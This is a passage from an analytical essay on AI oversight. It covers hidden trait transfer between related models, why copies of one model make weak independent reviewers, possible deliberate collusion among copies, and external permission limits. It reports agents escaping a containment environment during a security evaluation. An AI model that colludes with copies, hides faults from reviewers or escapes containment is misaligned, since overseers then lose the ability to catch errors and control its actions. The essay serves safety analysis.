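Shared ancestry makes a very large difference in these models, though it is not strictly necessary. The gap was smaller in the OLMo family, at 9.6 points against 2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

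Abilities can also pass from one model to another this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions. A copy of its base model learned from those answers, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student from a different base model, Nemotron, stayed at about 9%.

Drexler wanted developers to control what passes between components. In these experiments, something can pass from one model to another even after a filter has removed every visible trace of it. The risk is greatest when a company uses one model to write training data for a related model, as it naturally might when a family of models builds its own successor. The risk does not arise in the same way when two agents only exchange messages, because the messages don't change their weights.

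### Why copies are weaker checks

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which reprints a section of the 2019 report, Drexler bases trust on how components are arranged, without assuming that each one is trustworthy. He relies partly on having many diverse systems, and copies of one model don't provide that diversity. He also relies on systems exchanging little information and making one decision at a time, since free communication and repeated interaction make collusion easier.

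Copies can fail together without any collusion. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of serious faults. If five reviewers make their mistakes independently, all five miss a fault only 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000. Now suppose that half of the missed faults lie in a blind spot that every copy shares. If *s* is the share of faults in the blind spot and *m* is the chance of missing any other fault, the chance that all *k* copies miss is

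*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ

With *s* at 10% and *m* at about 11%, a single copy still misses 20%. Five copies miss 10%, and so would a thousand.

The AI Scientist's five combined reviews gave a similar result. Copies of a model do better when they can examine different evidence, as the agents in the Fermat project could.

Drexler suggested in 2023 that developers could make models more diverse through training, fine-tuning and prompts. Prompts look like the weakest option, because instructions made The AI Scientist's reviewer stricter without improving its judgments. Using different base models looks more promising. In the comparison by Domingues and colleagues, the same bad data changed some models greatly and others hardly at all, so a model from another family might detect a fault that models in the same family share. It would be only partly independent, since companies train on much of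 the same public text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

Copies of an AI system might also collude deliberately. Critics of Drexler's scheme argue that a copy may have no reason to expose another, because it can expect the other to reason and choose exactly as it does. Drexler's remedy is to give each system a single question, no memory of earlier rounds and few ways to communicate. This is practical for a panel of reviewers but much less so for agents that work on one problem for days, because they succeed partly by sharing what they find.

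### Controls around a general model

The best reply on Drexler's behalf is that external limits work regardless of what is inside the system. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares AI systems to human institutions, which get reliable work from imperfect people by dividing authority, setting budgets and reviewing results. Lean rejects an invalid proof whether a narrow prover or a general model wrote it. A model without permission to spend money can't spend it if the software enforces the rule.

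That condition is hard to meet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into another company's systems. Permissions for a general model have to withstand anything it is able to try, which is far more than a narrow system could do outside its task. Review is also limited, because an evaluator covers only what it measures, and at Anthropic, Claude now does much of the reviewing of code that Claude wrote.

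Drexler has suggested one way to recover some of the lost narrowness. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he warns that a coordinating model could direct enormous resources even if it had few abilities of its own. He proposes filtering what such a model learns in training and giving it selective access to other systems for whatever else it needs. Developers of coding agents have mostly put their most capable general models in charge instead. Robin's fixed script was even narrower than the coordinator Drexler proposes, but it suited a task whose steps hardly ever changed.
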